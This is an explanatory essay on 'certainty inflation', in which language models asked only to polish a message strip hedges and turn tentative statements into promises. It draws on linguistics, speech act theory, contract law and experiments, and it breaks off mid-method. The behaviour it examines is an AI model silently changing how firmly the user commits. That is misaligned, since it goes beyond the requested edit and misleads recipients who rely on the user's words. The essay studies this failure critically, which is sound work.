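# Certainty inflation when language models rewrite tentative messages

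## What hedges do in a message, and which can be removed safely

Certainty inflation is an error in which a language model, asked to rewrite a person's text without changing its meaning, makes it sound more certain. When a user has a model polish an everyday message, the recipient never sees the draft, so they cannot notice the error before making plans based on the new version.

Ordinary office software now offers this kind of rewriting. In Google Docs, for example, Gemini can rephrase a passage or make it more formal, concise or detailed. A writer who asks for a more concise version has not asked to sound more certain.

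Suppose a colleague wants a report, and the user drafts this reply: "I may be able to send the report by Friday." The model rewrites it as: "I will send the report by Friday." The rewrite is three words shorter and keeps the topic and date, but it removes the warning that the report might be late. The colleague would now book the Friday meeting instead of looking for another source for the figures.

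Similar worries predate today's models. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) described Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers three short replies to an incoming email. If the email proposes a meeting time, one reply might be "Tuesday works for me!" The user didn't write that commitment, but at least reads all of it before choosing it. When a model rewrites a message, the user has already decided how firmly to speak, and the model can change that in the middle of a sentence it otherwise improves.

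### Hedges, boosters and commitment

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a statement weaker or more tentative, such as "may", "perhaps" or "I think". Linguists have used the term since the early 1970s. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it more broadly to words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", so his list also includes strengthening words such as "very" and "really". His main examples concern membership in a category. For example, a penguin is "sort of" a bird, whereas a robin just is one. Later work on academic prose used the term only for words and phrases that weaken a statement. For Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, a hedge shows either that a writer lacks commitment to the truth of a statement or that the writer would rather not express that commitment categorically. A writer can therefore be completely sure of something and still hedge it.

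A booster, such as "definitely" or "clearly", makes a statement stronger. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, also gives "obviously" and "demonstrate" as examples. A hedged sentence and a boosted one can differ by a single word. In the University of Vermont's student handout *Stance Taking and Reporting Verbs*, almond production "may endanger" butterflies and bees in the hedged version of a sentence and "will endanger" them in the boosted version, the same swap as in the message about Friday.

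Hedges of doubt and boosters both belong to a wider class called epistemic markers, which covers any wording that shows how sure the writer is or what the claim is based on. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how models alter these markers, also counts verbs like "suggest" and attributions like "according to". A reader of "According to Dana, the report is finished" learns that the sender has not checked, even though the sentence contains no "may" or "perhaps".

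The level of commitment is how firmly a sender commits to doing something. It ranges from mentioning a possibility to making a promise, and whether a statement is a promise depends on more than its verb. Hyland uses "commitment" differently, to mean how far a writer stands behind the truth of a claim. The two can differ in the same message. "The report will definitely be late" expresses strong certainty but doesn't commit the sender to doing anything. Someone who writes "I promise to try" has committed to making an effort, even though the outcome is uncertain.

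### The user's certainty and the model's

Much of the research on language models and confidence examines whether a model sounds sure only when it is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with prompts that told them to express their certainty. On average, 47% of the answers that the models gave with expressions of certainty were wrong. To fix that, developers would have to improve calibration, the match between a model's wording and its accuracy.

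Fidelity to a user's certainty is a different property, and certainty inflation is a failure of fidelity. Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both calibration and whether a claim is true. They illustrate this with two reports of the same experiment. In one, the writers have evidence to suggest that X may cause Y, and in the other, they conclude that X causes Y. Even if X does cause Y, the second report is an unfaithful rewrite of the first, because the writers of the first did not claim that much.

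A well-calibrated model could sometimes correct a user's unnecessary hedges about facts. If a user drafts "I think Canberra is the capital of Australia", the model has good grounds to point out that "I think" is superfluous. It has no such grounds with the line about Friday, because the model can't determine from general knowledge how busy the sender's week is, whether she wants to spend it on this report or whether her manager will release the report. The hedge that the rewrite removes is the model's best evidence on all of those points.

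### The jobs a hedge can do

People hedge for different reasons, and what a reader loses when a hedge is removed depends on the reason. Here are variations on the same message.

| What the hedge expresses | Draft | Without the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | I think the report is finished. | The report is finished. |
| Doubt about one's ability | I may be able to send the report by Friday. | I can send the report by Friday. |
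| Lack of authority | As far as I'm concerned, you could have the report by Friday. | You can have the report by Friday. |
| An undecided intention | I might send the report by Friday. | I will send the report by Friday. |
| A condition | I can send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive. | I can send the report by Friday. |
| Politeness | Could you possibly send the report by Friday? | Please send the report by Friday. |

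Linguists have studied hedges most closely in academic writing, where they mainly express doubt about a fact. Hyland explains that scientists often write "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y" to specify what is actually known. He finds that hedges also protect the writer's reputation in case the claim turns out wrong, and show respect for readers by leaving them room to disagree. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, he counted about 85 hedges per paper, with "may", "would" and "possible" the most frequent.

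A message about what the sender will do can be uncertain in more ways than a research claim. A biologist who writes that a gene may contribute to some mechanism does not have to decide whether it will. Someone writing about her plans for Friday needs time, permission and a decision to go ahead, any one of which may be missing. An employee might have finished a report and want to share it, but still write "could" because someone else approves what leaves the department. If a model changes that to "can", the message wrongly implies that she has the authority to share it.

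A polite hedge need not report any doubt. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) describes close parallels in how speakers of different languages build polite utterances, and it includes hedging among the devices they use. A hedged request imposes less on the other person's freedom to act. The book also counts offers and promises as ways of being friendly, so the polite version of a message is not always the tentative one. A model asked for a warmer tone could add warmth by making a commitment firmer.

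Lakoff gives an example of tentative wording with a firm meaning. A sergeant tells a private, "You might want to close that window." Lakoff observes that, strictly speaking, the sergeant gave no order, but essentially he did. No private would take "might" to mean he had a choice, so replacing the line with "Close that window" wouldn't change what he has to do.

So nobody can tell a hedge's function from the word alone. Hyland calls it hazardous to assign a particular function to any given form, and adds that a single motive is often impossible to identify. In the message about Friday, the sender may not know whether she'll have time, or she may be fairly sure she won't and be letting her colleague down gently.

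### "May be able to", word by word

In the draft, "may" means that the sender doesn't know whether what follows will turn out to be true, and "be able to" refers to capacity, which here means having the time, the data and whatever else the report needs. The sender is therefore saying that they might have what they need to send the report by Friday.

The message doesn't state an intention. If the sender has time on Thursday and uses it for something else, she hasn't contradicted what she wrote, though her colleague might fairly think her unhelpful. Someone who asks for a report and gets the reply "I may be able to" will usually infer that the sender is willing, since otherwise she would have little reason to mention her ability. He can reasonably conclude that she'll probably send it if she can, but he still doesn't know whether she can.

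Taking the phrase apart one piece at a time shows how far the rewrite travels:

- Without "may", the line becomes "I am able to send the report by Friday". The doubt about capacity has gone. There is still no intention.
- Without "be able to", it becomes "I may send the report by Friday". Now capacity is no longer the issue, and sending is one option among others.
- Without either, it becomes "I send the report by Friday", which nobody would write. The sentence needs another verb form to talk about the future, and the model supplies "will".

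Besides deleting words, the edit therefore settles whether the sender can do the thing and whether she means to, both of which she had left open. It also adds "will", which *boostering your introduction and conclusion* (2016), a blog post on academic writing, lists first among its boosters. When a sender uses "will" about her own deliberate act, to the person who asked for it, she sounds a lot like she is committing to do it, even though "will" can also be a bare prediction, as in "it will rain".

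### Google's "Unhedge" prompt

Google published a sample prompt, "Unhedge", for developers who build on its Gemini models. It shows what happens when an editor treats all of these hedges as one thing. Its stated purpose is to remove hedging and so make writing "more persuasive". An older copy, Google's *Rewrite a sentence to be more assertive*, has the same examples under a title that also serves as the instruction. The prompt contains four pairs of sentences labeled "Hedged" and "Unhedged". The developer adds a new hedged sentence and the model continues the pattern, so the four pairs in effect define hedging for the model.

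People who run this prompt have asked to sound more assertive, so its output is not certainty inflation in the strict sense. Whether a model should simply comply with such a request is a separate question. The pairs are useful because they group very different edits under one label.

A rewrite can turn "I think the report might be ready by tomorrow" into "The report will be ready by tomorrow". "I think" marks the forecast as one person's estimate, and "might" marks it as only one possible outcome. Removing both turns a tentative forecast into a definite one. After reading the rewrite, someone who would have kept tomorrow afternoon flexible might invite the client instead.

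"It seems to me like we could use a vacation day" becomes "We need a vacation day". From this example, the model would learn to drop "it seems to me" and to replace "could use", a mild way of saying that something would be welcome, with "need". Dropping "to me" also turns one person's opinion about the group into a statement on behalf of the group, which may not have been consulted.

Rewriting "If you don't mind could you send me the address of that person?" as "Please send me their address" mainly changes the manners. In both versions the sender asks the same reader for the same address. "If you don't mind" has the grammar of a condition, but it is a stock polite formula. In University of Oregon's *Politeness*, a dinner guest at a formal function asks for a plate using both "could you please" and "if you don't mind" in one sentence. A recipient might find the shorter version brisk. The longer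 wording also makes it easier to decline, which matters a little here because the address belongs to a third person.

The odd one out is "It is obvious that the children do enjoy playing with the trains", which becomes "The children enjoy playing with trains". "It is obvious that" is a booster, a close relative of Hyland's "obviously", and the "do" adds emphasis as well. Taking them out should weaken the sentence, if it does anything. The prompt nevertheless files them under hedging. What the four pairs share is position more than meaning, since in each of them the words in front of the main claim disappear. (The rewrite also turns "the trains" into "trains", so a remark about a particular set of toys becomes a broader one about what these children like.)

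Removing a booster such as "definitely" probably makes little difference to the reader. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, both when it opened with a booster and when it was stated plainly. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The participants were judging quiz answers from an AI, not email from a colleague, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to email. If the pattern does hold there, though, a rewrite can make a message sound certain just by deleting the hedge, without adding a booster.

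Google includes a sample response with the prompt. The draft begins "I think the other option fit better" and continues "with what I perceive are the company's values". The output is "The other option fits better with the company's values". This removes the writer's doubt about whether the option fits and about what the company's values are, though a newcomer to the company might have good reason for the second doubt. The output also corrects "fit" to "fits", and a user who welcomes that correction can miss the loss of the hedges in the same sentence.

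### A substitution test

Whether a hedge can be removed safely depends on the sentence, so a list of forbidden or protected words is not enough. Deleting "possibly" from "Could you possibly send the report by Friday?" only makes the request slightly less polite. In "I could possibly send the report by Friday", the same deletion hides the writer's doubt about meeting the deadline.

A better guide is whether removing the hedge would change what the recipient is entitled to expect. If not, the hedge can go. Otherwise, the edit has changed the message and not just its style.

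The word "entitled" matters because people can expect more than a message justifies. An optimistic colleague may read "I may be able to" and count on the report anyway, but that is his mistake, and the sender can point to her words, which she can't do after the rewrite. "Anything" includes what the sender will do, what the recipient can believe about the world, such as whether a report is finished, and what he can treat as his own decision, such as whether to say no.

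The hedge in the message about Friday can't be removed safely, because "I will" gives the colleague a right to expect the report and "I may be able to" did not. The same is true of the report that might be ready by tomorrow and of the line about the company's values, whose reader could now conclude that the writer knows what those values are. The change is smaller in the vacation day example, but a manager could reasonably conclude from "we need" that the team is worn out. The hedge can be removed safely from the sergeant's window example, and almost as safely from the one about the children and their trains. It can also be removed from the request for the address if the two people write to each other often. From a stranger, "if you don't mind" could be a real question, which would be lost if the phrase were deleted.

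Sometimes a writer should remove a hedge that fails the test, because the doubt behind it has been resolved. Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as common in the articles. Textbook authors mostly present claims that a field has come to accept, through new evidence or at least agreement, so they can state flatly what the first researchers hedged. Likewise, if the sender finishes the report on Thursday morning, "I will send the report by Friday" becomes the right thing to write. But nothing resolves the doubt in the few seconds between a draft and its rewrite.

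### Stacked hedges

A model still need not keep every hedge. Nervous writers stack them, as in "I think I might possibly be able to send the report by Friday", and *boostering your introduction and conclusion* compares finding the point in over-hedged prose to chewing cotton wool. Experienced writers stack hedges too. Hyland quotes a physics article with "may possibly" and a philosophy article with "might possibly".

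By this test, two of the three hedges here can be removed. Removing "possibly" leaves "I think I might be able to send the report by Friday", and removing "I think" as well leaves "I might be able to send the report by Friday". Neither change gives the colleague more right to expect the report, because "might" already expresses the doubt that the other hedges repeat. Lakoff noticed something similar with intensifiers, where each further "very" in a string adds less than the one before. He did not extend the point to "might", but the parallel seems fair. Removing "might" too leaves "I am able to send the report by Friday", which gives the colleague more reason to expect the report than the sender did.

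The order of the edits can hide this inflation. For example, "I think I might be able to" could become "I think I'll be able to", then "I'll be able to", then "I will". Each version differs from the previous one by only a word or two, so a hurried reader who compares only neighboring versions could approve every step, even though the last one overstates the user's certainty. To catch this, the reader has to compare each version with the user's original draft.

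Some people also stack hedges as a gentle way of declining. A colleague who has worked with the sender for years may know that "I think I might possibly be able to" means no, and find someone else. If the message is trimmed to "I might be able to", he may think the sender could still say yes, and wait. Whether the trimmed line passes the test depends on the history between the two people, which the words don't show and the model has usually not seen.

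## How a change of wording turns a tentative statement into a promise

A sender who writes "I may be able to send the report by Friday" tells a colleague what she might manage that week, but if the wording becomes "I will send the report by Friday", he is also entitled to expect it from her. Philosophers study this difference in speech act theory, which deals with what people do when they speak, such as stating, warning, asking or promising.

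### Describing the world and committing to act

The theory goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences look like statements but don't describe anything. Someone who says "I promise to come" in the right circumstances is making a promise, not reporting an earlier one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, Austin's wider idea was that every use of language has this performative side. Even someone who writes "The report is finished" is vouching for a fact.

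Austin also distinguished three acts that a person can perform with a single utterance. This distinction has become close to canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). In the message about Friday, the locutionary act is writing the words with their usual meaning. The illocutionary act is what the sender does in writing them, which may be to promise. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by writing them, such as getting her colleague to book a meeting room. A user who asks a model for smoother wording wants to change the locutionary act and keep the illocutionary one, but replacing "may be able to" with "will" changes both.

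Searle (1965), who developed Austin's ideas, took the basic unit of communication to be the act of producing a sentence under certain conditions, rather than the sentence itself. The same words can therefore be a promise from one person and a forecast from another. Searle later sorted speech acts largely by their point. A promise is meant to oblige the speaker to do something, whereas a statement is meant to represent how things are. A speaker whose statement doesn't match the facts should correct it, but one who has made a promise should make the facts match it, in this case by sending the report.

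Searle also worked out what has to be true for someone to make a sincere promise. These are the main conditions in the list that Ogleznev, in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, quotes, applied to the report:

- The speaker talks about a future act of her own, here sending the report.
- The hearer would rather she did it than not, and she believes this. The colleague asked for the report, so he presumably wants it.
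- It isn't obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway. If the report goes out every Friday as a matter of routine, "I will send it" is only a reminder.
- She intends to do it.
- She intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it.

The colleague's request already satisfies the condition about his preference, and probably the one about routine. The draft specifies the act and the day. So the message met most of the conditions for a promise before the model rewrote it, and the words "may be able to" kept it from being one.

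The last two conditions concern the sender's intentions, which a model can't supply by changing a verb. On a strict reading of Searle, a user who never meant to bind herself hasn't made a proper promise. Pratt (2014), in *Some Features of Promises and Their Obligations*, says that a promising speaker has to let the hearer know she intends to bind herself. A rewritten message could arguably communicate that intention even if the user only skimmed the message and never meant to bind herself.

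Saying the words of a promise doesn't always create one. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and so promises nothing. David Hume, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, found it mysterious that a form of words and an intention could together create an obligation, and compared this to transubstantiation. Someone who sends a rewrite unread is a little like the sleeper, because the software has written a promise that nobody intended. Unlike the sleeper, she could have read the words first, and her colleague can't tell that she didn't.

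### Three uses of "I will"

"Will" can express a prediction, an intention or a promise. "I will be exhausted by Friday" is a prediction. If the sender tells her partner "I will work on the report on Thursday evening" to explain why she won't be cooking, she is probably stating an intention. If she writes "I will send you the report by Friday" to the colleague who asked for it, he will take it as a promise.

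One way to tell a prediction, an intention and a promise apart is to consider what follows if the thing doesn't happen. If the sender feels fine on Friday, her prediction was wrong. If she watches a film on Thursday evening, she has changed her mind, which she was free to do. If her colleague gets no report, she has broken a promise and let him down.

Another way is to see whether the other person can release the sender from what she said. The colleague can release her from a promise by writing back, "Don't worry about Friday, Monday is fine", but nobody can release her from a prediction that she'll be exhausted.

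The colleague has good reason to read "I will" as a commitment, even without the word "promise", because he asked for a particular thing, the sender seems to control whether he gets it, she knows that he'll plan around her answer, and she has expressed no reservation. The setting can strengthen or weaken that reading. If he had asked "Can I count on it?", the reply "I will send it by Friday" could hardly be read any other way. The same words in the sender's own to-do list would be closer to a plan, even if her colleagues can open the list.

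A model that sees only the draft may not know which of these situations the user is in. "Will" might be harmless in a note to her partner but a serious change in an email to a client.

### A six-step scale of commitment

There are several levels of commitment between ignoring a request and promising to meet it. Each message in this table answers the colleague who asked for the report.

| Step | Level of commitment | Message | If no report arrives |
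|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No commitment | I see that you need the report by Friday. | She never said that she would send it. |
| 1 | Possibility | I may be able to send the report by Friday. | She had warned him. |
| 2 | Likelihood | I will probably be able to send the report by Friday. | He can question her estimate. |
| 3 | Intention | I plan to send the report by Friday. | He can ask why her plan changed and why she didn't tell him. |
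| 4 | Conditional undertaking | I will send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday. | She broke her word only if the figures arrived. |
| 5 | Promise | I will send the report by Friday. | She broke her word. |

The steps rank the messages by how firmly they bind the sender, not by how likely the report is to arrive. Suppose the sales figures come on time only one week in five. With the message at step 4, the colleague then has a poor chance of getting the report, much poorer than with the one at step 2. But if the figures do come, the sender owes him the report, whereas a sender who wrote "probably" never owes it. Likewise, someone can plan to do something she privately doubts she'll manage.

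There is some evidence about how well statements at different steps predict what people do. For *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), Turmunkh worked with Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder on data from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the final, two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averages over $20,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk briefly before choosing, and nearly everyone tries to sound as if they will split.

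Contestants who made explicit, unconditional statements such as "I will split" were 22 percentage points more likely to split. Those who made implicit statements such as "I want to split" or "I came to split" were 12 points more likely. Conditional statements such as "I will split if you split" did not predict whether a contestant would split. The researchers attribute this to a dislike of outright lies, which leads people who plan to steal to prefer wording that they can later defend as true. *Malleable Lies* (2019), the study's published version, also reports that conditional or implicit wording was associated with less cooperation.

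"I will" beat "I want to", which fits the scale, but the weak result for conditional statements doesn't. The condition in the game show was unusual, though, because neither contestant could see the other's choice before making their own, so someone who stole could always claim to have expected a theft. If the sender's condition is that the sales figures arrive by Wednesday, her colleague can find out whether they did. "I will send the report if I find the time" has the same grammar, but only she knows whether she found the time. A conditional commitment belongs at step 4 only if the recipient can check the condition, and otherwise it belongs nearer to step 1.

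### Edits that move a message up the scale

The smallest change that can turn a tentative statement into a promise is a different modal verb. "I may be able to send the report by Friday" is at step 1, "I should be able to send the report by Friday" is at step 2, and "I will send the report by Friday" is a promise, the top step. "I can send the report by Friday" is harder to place. It literally expresses only an ability, but if the colleague asked "Could you send it by Friday?", he'll most likely take it as a yes.

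Deleting a condition turns step 4 into step 5. "I will send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday" makes the sender responsible only for her own work. Without the if-clause, she is also responsible for the work of whoever compiles the figures. The clause comes at the end and makes up half the sentence, so it's an obvious cut if the user asked for a shorter message.

Adding a date can set a deadline and can also remove a condition. If the draft says "I will send the report" and the model adds "by Friday", the message stays at step 5, but the sender will have broken her word if she hasn't sent the report by then. If the draft says "I will send the report when the figures are in", and the model replaces the last part with "by Friday" because the colleague's email mentions Friday, her promise also no longer depends on the figures. Vagueness gives the person making a promise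 some protection, even in court. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* explains that some promises are too indefinite to enforce.

Dropping "try to" is an easy change to miss, because both versions can be promises. "I will try to send the report by Friday" commits the sender to making an effort, while "I will send the report by Friday" commits her to a result. Anyone rating the two on the scale must therefore choose which act to judge. The first version is at step 5 for trying but closer to step 3 for sending, since the sender states an aim and admits that she may not achieve it. Sending is the act to judge, because the colleague needs the report.

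Some polite formulas have a similar effect without using "will" or "promise". "I hope to send the report on Friday" could become "I look forward to sending you the report on Friday". People look forward to things they expect to happen, so the colleague will assume that the report is coming. Changing "I" to "we" also has a large effect, because it commits a team that may not have heard about the message.

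A single rewrite can combine several of these edits. A model could reduce "I'll try to get the report to you by Friday if the figures come in, but it might be Monday" to "I'll get the report to you by Friday." The rewrite drops the "try", the condition and the warning about Monday, which was probably the most useful part for someone arranging a meeting.

### What the law adds

Most workplace messages create no contract, even when they are promises in the everyday sense. A sender who misses a Friday deadline will at worst annoy a colleague. The law is still useful here because lawyers have had to decide what counts as a promise when the two sides remember its meaning differently.

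The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the standard summary of US contract law. The Restatement isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 2, which Open Casebook's *Introduction* reprints, defines a promise as a "manifestation of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way", made in a way that justifies the other person "in understanding that a commitment has been made".

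"I plan to send the report by Friday" would fit the first half of that definition but usually not the second, so it usually isn't a promise. A colleague who reads "I plan to" knows that the plan can change. "I think the report will be ready by Friday" is usually not a promise either, because it expresses the sender's opinion and leaves open whether she'll do anything about it.

Because the definition uses the word "justify", a court applying it would look at what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand, not at what the sender privately meant. The same standard governs offers, which section 24, in Open Casebook's *Formation*, defines as a show of willingness that justifies another person in thinking that he can conclude the bargain by agreeing to it. Open Casebook's *The Bargain* describes how this more objective approach replaced an older theory based on the meeting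 of two wills. The English jurist Frederick Pollock came to hold that a promisor is bound because he has expressed himself so "as to entitle the other party to rely on his action".

A user whose message was rewritten has a weaker defense under this approach than under Searle's. She can't easily say that she didn't intend to commit herself, because her colleague saw only "I will". It also doesn't help her much that a model chose the verb, because Section 2 treats the person who manifests the intention as the promisor, and she sent the message.

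Even so, a promise alone is usually not enough to form a contract. Section 1 defines a contract as a promise, or set of promises, that the law will enforce or otherwise treats as a duty. Under section 17, which Verkerke reprints, a contract normally requires a bargain in which both sides agree to an exchange and each gives something for what it gets, called consideration. The colleague offered nothing in return for the report, so there was no bargain.

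Outside the office, the same edit can matter more. Suppose a freelance designer drafts "I may be able to deliver the artwork by Friday" to a client, and a model changes it to "I will deliver the artwork by Friday". If they are negotiating a price, the message could become part of a bargain. Under Section 21, a contract can form even if the parties don't intend the promise to be legally binding, although they may prevent this by making clear that it should have no legal effect. A line such as "please don't treat this as a firm commitment" could do that, but a model rewriting the message to be concise might remove it as padding.

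A promise can also bind the promisor without a bargain, under the rule quoted in full in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*. The rule applies if she should reasonably have expected someone to act on the promise, if that person did act, and if a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it. The court may limit the remedy. If the client turned another designer away because of "I will", he has an argument under section 90. If the message still said "I may be able to", his claim would fail because there was no promise to rely on.

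Samuel Williston, a scholar of contract law, named this doctrine promissory estoppel in 1920. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, some people initially expected the rule to apply only to gifts within families and to charities, but courts have gone further. One example is *Drennan v. Star Paving*, a California Supreme Court opinion in the online collection SCOCAL. A contractor had used a paving company's bid when he bid for a larger job, and the company then refused to do the work at that price. The court held that his reliance made the company's offer irrevocable.

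That opinion quotes an earlier version of section 90, which covered only action by the promisee that was "of a definite and substantial character". The current version drops that phrase and adds reliance by a third person. The addition is relevant here because emails can be forwarded. The client may forward "I will deliver the artwork by Friday" to a printer, who reserves a press for the weekend without having spoken to the designer.

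### Experiments on making and breaking promises

People often act on promises that no court would enforce. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment in which pairs of anonymous students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game for real money. Player A could end the game at once, which paid each player $5 ($7 in some sessions), or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which paid B $10 whatever the result and paid A $12 unless the die came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

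In some sessions, B could first send A a nonbinding handwritten message. When the message contained a promise, 79% of the A players trusted B, compared with 37% when it didn't or when B sent no message. B rolled the die in 79% of the cases with a promise and 33% of those without.

The B players chose what to write, and those who already meant to cooperate may have been readier to promise. Their 79% may therefore partly reflect the kind of person who promises, as well as the effect of promising. The figures for the A players are easier to interpret because the researchers formed the pairs at random, so there is no reason to expect that the A players who received promises were more trusting than the others. The messages themselves probably made the difference, though those with a promise may also have been friendlier.

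Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent as a promise, so their experiment can't separate step 3 from step 5. It does show that recipients take risks based on unenforceable statements. Another team ran a double-blind version to check whether people kept their promises only because the experimenters might find out. The results, reported in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

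Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, tested the effect of the promise more directly. They offered online workers in the United States either 5 cents or 15 cents, and randomly varied the conditions attached to the larger sum. Some workers had to promise to return 5 cents later, typing the words "I promise". Others were only asked to return 5 cents, and a control group was told that they could return 5 cents or a different amount. At the end, the researchers told everyone that keeping the money would have no negative consequences. Among workers who had taken the 15 cents, 95% of those who promised returned at least 5 cents, compared with 74% of those who were only asked and 33% of the control group. With $2 at stake and $1 to return, 89% of those who promised still paid.

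This suggests that an inflated statement might occasionally come true, because a sender who notices that her message now says "I will" may work late on Thursday to live up to it. Charness and Dufwenberg think that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that expectations couldn't account for the effect and concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. But either motive requires the sender to know what she has promised, and she may not have noticed the edit. In both experiments, too, keeping the promise was entirely within the promisor's power, whereas the sender may need sales figures that another department hasn't sent.

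The workers were free not to promise, and some took the 5 cents instead. A few of them said they wanted to avoid a commitment. A user who writes "I may be able to" has made much the same choice, and a rewrite that turns those words into a promise reverses it.

Breaking a promise also has social consequences, which Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley studied in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014). In one experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress*, they paid 60 students for each puzzle solved and paired each student with a volunteer who promised to solve 10 puzzles for them. The researchers secretly told the volunteers to solve 5, 10 or 15. The students were happier with a kept promise than with a broken one, but 15 puzzles made them no happier than 10. They also thought that volunteers who fell short had put in less effort, but gave no extra credit for effort to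 those who exceeded their promise.

A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows how people rated promises on a scale from −5 to 5. At the time of the outcome, they rated a broken promise at about −3, a kept one at about 4 and an exceeded one at about 3. So a sender who promises something by Friday gains little by delivering it on Wednesday but loses a lot by missing the deadline. If she misses it, her colleague may also conclude that she didn't try hard, even though she had written in her draft that she might not have the time. These experiments had no group whose partner said only "I may be able to solve 10", so they can't show how much a hedge would have reduced the disappointment.

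### What a lost hedge can cost: an invented example

Suppose the sender has a 60% chance of delivering the report by Friday. Her colleague needs the figures for a client meeting. He can keep a backup, say by having an analyst prepare a rougher version, which costs him 100. If he has no backup and the report doesn't come, he loses 1,000. (All the numbers here are invented, and the currency doesn't matter.)

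Without the backup, his expected loss is the chance of failure times 1,000. Dropping the backup makes sense only if that loss is less than 100, so the chance of failure must be below 10%. "I may be able to send the report by Friday" doesn't suggest a risk that low, so he keeps the backup and pays 100.

Now he receives "I will send the report by Friday" and reads it as 95% certain. He calculates an expected loss of 50, which is less than the 100 the analyst costs, so he cancels the analyst. But the sender's circumstances haven't changed, and the chance of failure is still 40%. The recipient's true expected loss is therefore 400, so the change of wording has made him worse off by 300 on average.

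In six cases out of ten, the report arrives and he saves 100. In the other four, he loses 1,000 instead of 100. Because the stronger wording seems to have worked well most of the time, both of them might think the model improved the message. Someone who judges rewrites by whether anybody complained would need several Fridays to discover the problem.

The wording only matters if it changes the colleague's decision about the backup. If the backup cost 500, he would drop it whenever he thought the chance of failure was below 50%, so a hedge that he read as a 60% chance of success would lead him to the same decision as "I will". Inflation could also help him. If the sender was too modest and really had a 98% chance of delivering, dropping the backup would cost him 20 on average instead of 100. At those odds, a rewrite that weakened a well-founded "I will" to "I may be able to" would waste 80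 on average. But an unnecessary backup can never cost more than 100, while a missing one can cost 1,000, so sounding too sure is the larger danger in this example.

The 95% is also an assumption, and a high one for strangers. When Woike and Kanngiesser asked other people to guess how many of the workers had kept their typed promise, the average guess was 58%, while the true figure was 95%. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A players who had received a promise guessed on average that 64% of B players would roll the die. The legal scholars Stone and Stremitzer discuss a related prediction, that people rely too little on a promise when they think the person who made it will have a selfish reason to break it. A colleague who trusted "I will" that little would keep his backup, and the edit would do him no harm. The edit is more likely to do harm when the two have worked together for years, because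 he has learned that she does what she says she'll do.

A condition could help the recipient even more than a hedge. Suppose the sender's only doubt is whether the sales figures will arrive by Wednesday, which has a 60% chance of happening, and the recipient can cancel the analyst for free until then. If she writes "I will send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday", he can wait until Wednesday and pay the analyst's fee of 100 only if the figures haven't arrived. His expected cost is 40, compared with 100 if she writes the vaguer "may" and 400 if a model deletes the if-clause.

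## How often models change the certainty of a text they paraphrase

The most detailed measurements of how often models change a text's certainty come from a June 2026 study by Belem and colleagues. They had five models rewrite scientific and medical sentences and checked whether each rewrite expressed the same level of certainty as its source. The share that didn't ranged from about one in eight to three in four, depending on the model and task.

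### Defining a change in certainty

The definition starts from an imagined function, c, that gives every text a certainty between 0 and 1. The change in a single rewrite is the certainty of the output minus the certainty of the source:

δ = c(output) − c(source)

Suppose a model rewrites "I may be able to send the report by Friday", which scores 0.5, as "I will send the report by Friday", which scores 0.95. Then δ is +0.45. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. If a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 20 less certain, its certainty distortion is 50% and its inflation-to-deflation ratio is 1.5. A change of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.45, so certainty distortion measures how common changes are, not how large they are.

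No existing tool reliably measures how paraphrasing changes a text's certainty. The researchers first tried classifiers, small language models trained on human ratings of certainty, which score each text separately. They detected weakened sentences but missed most strengthened ones, because they already gave ordinary statements scores near the maximum. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that a disease process was important, and 0.999 to a version in which the findings "strongly support" it.

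So they had a model judge compare the two texts directly:

1. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which is which.
2. It writes out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. The researchers repeat the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because model judges tend to be sensitive to position.
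4. If both runs give the same answer, it stands. If both favor the same text to different degrees, the weaker answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

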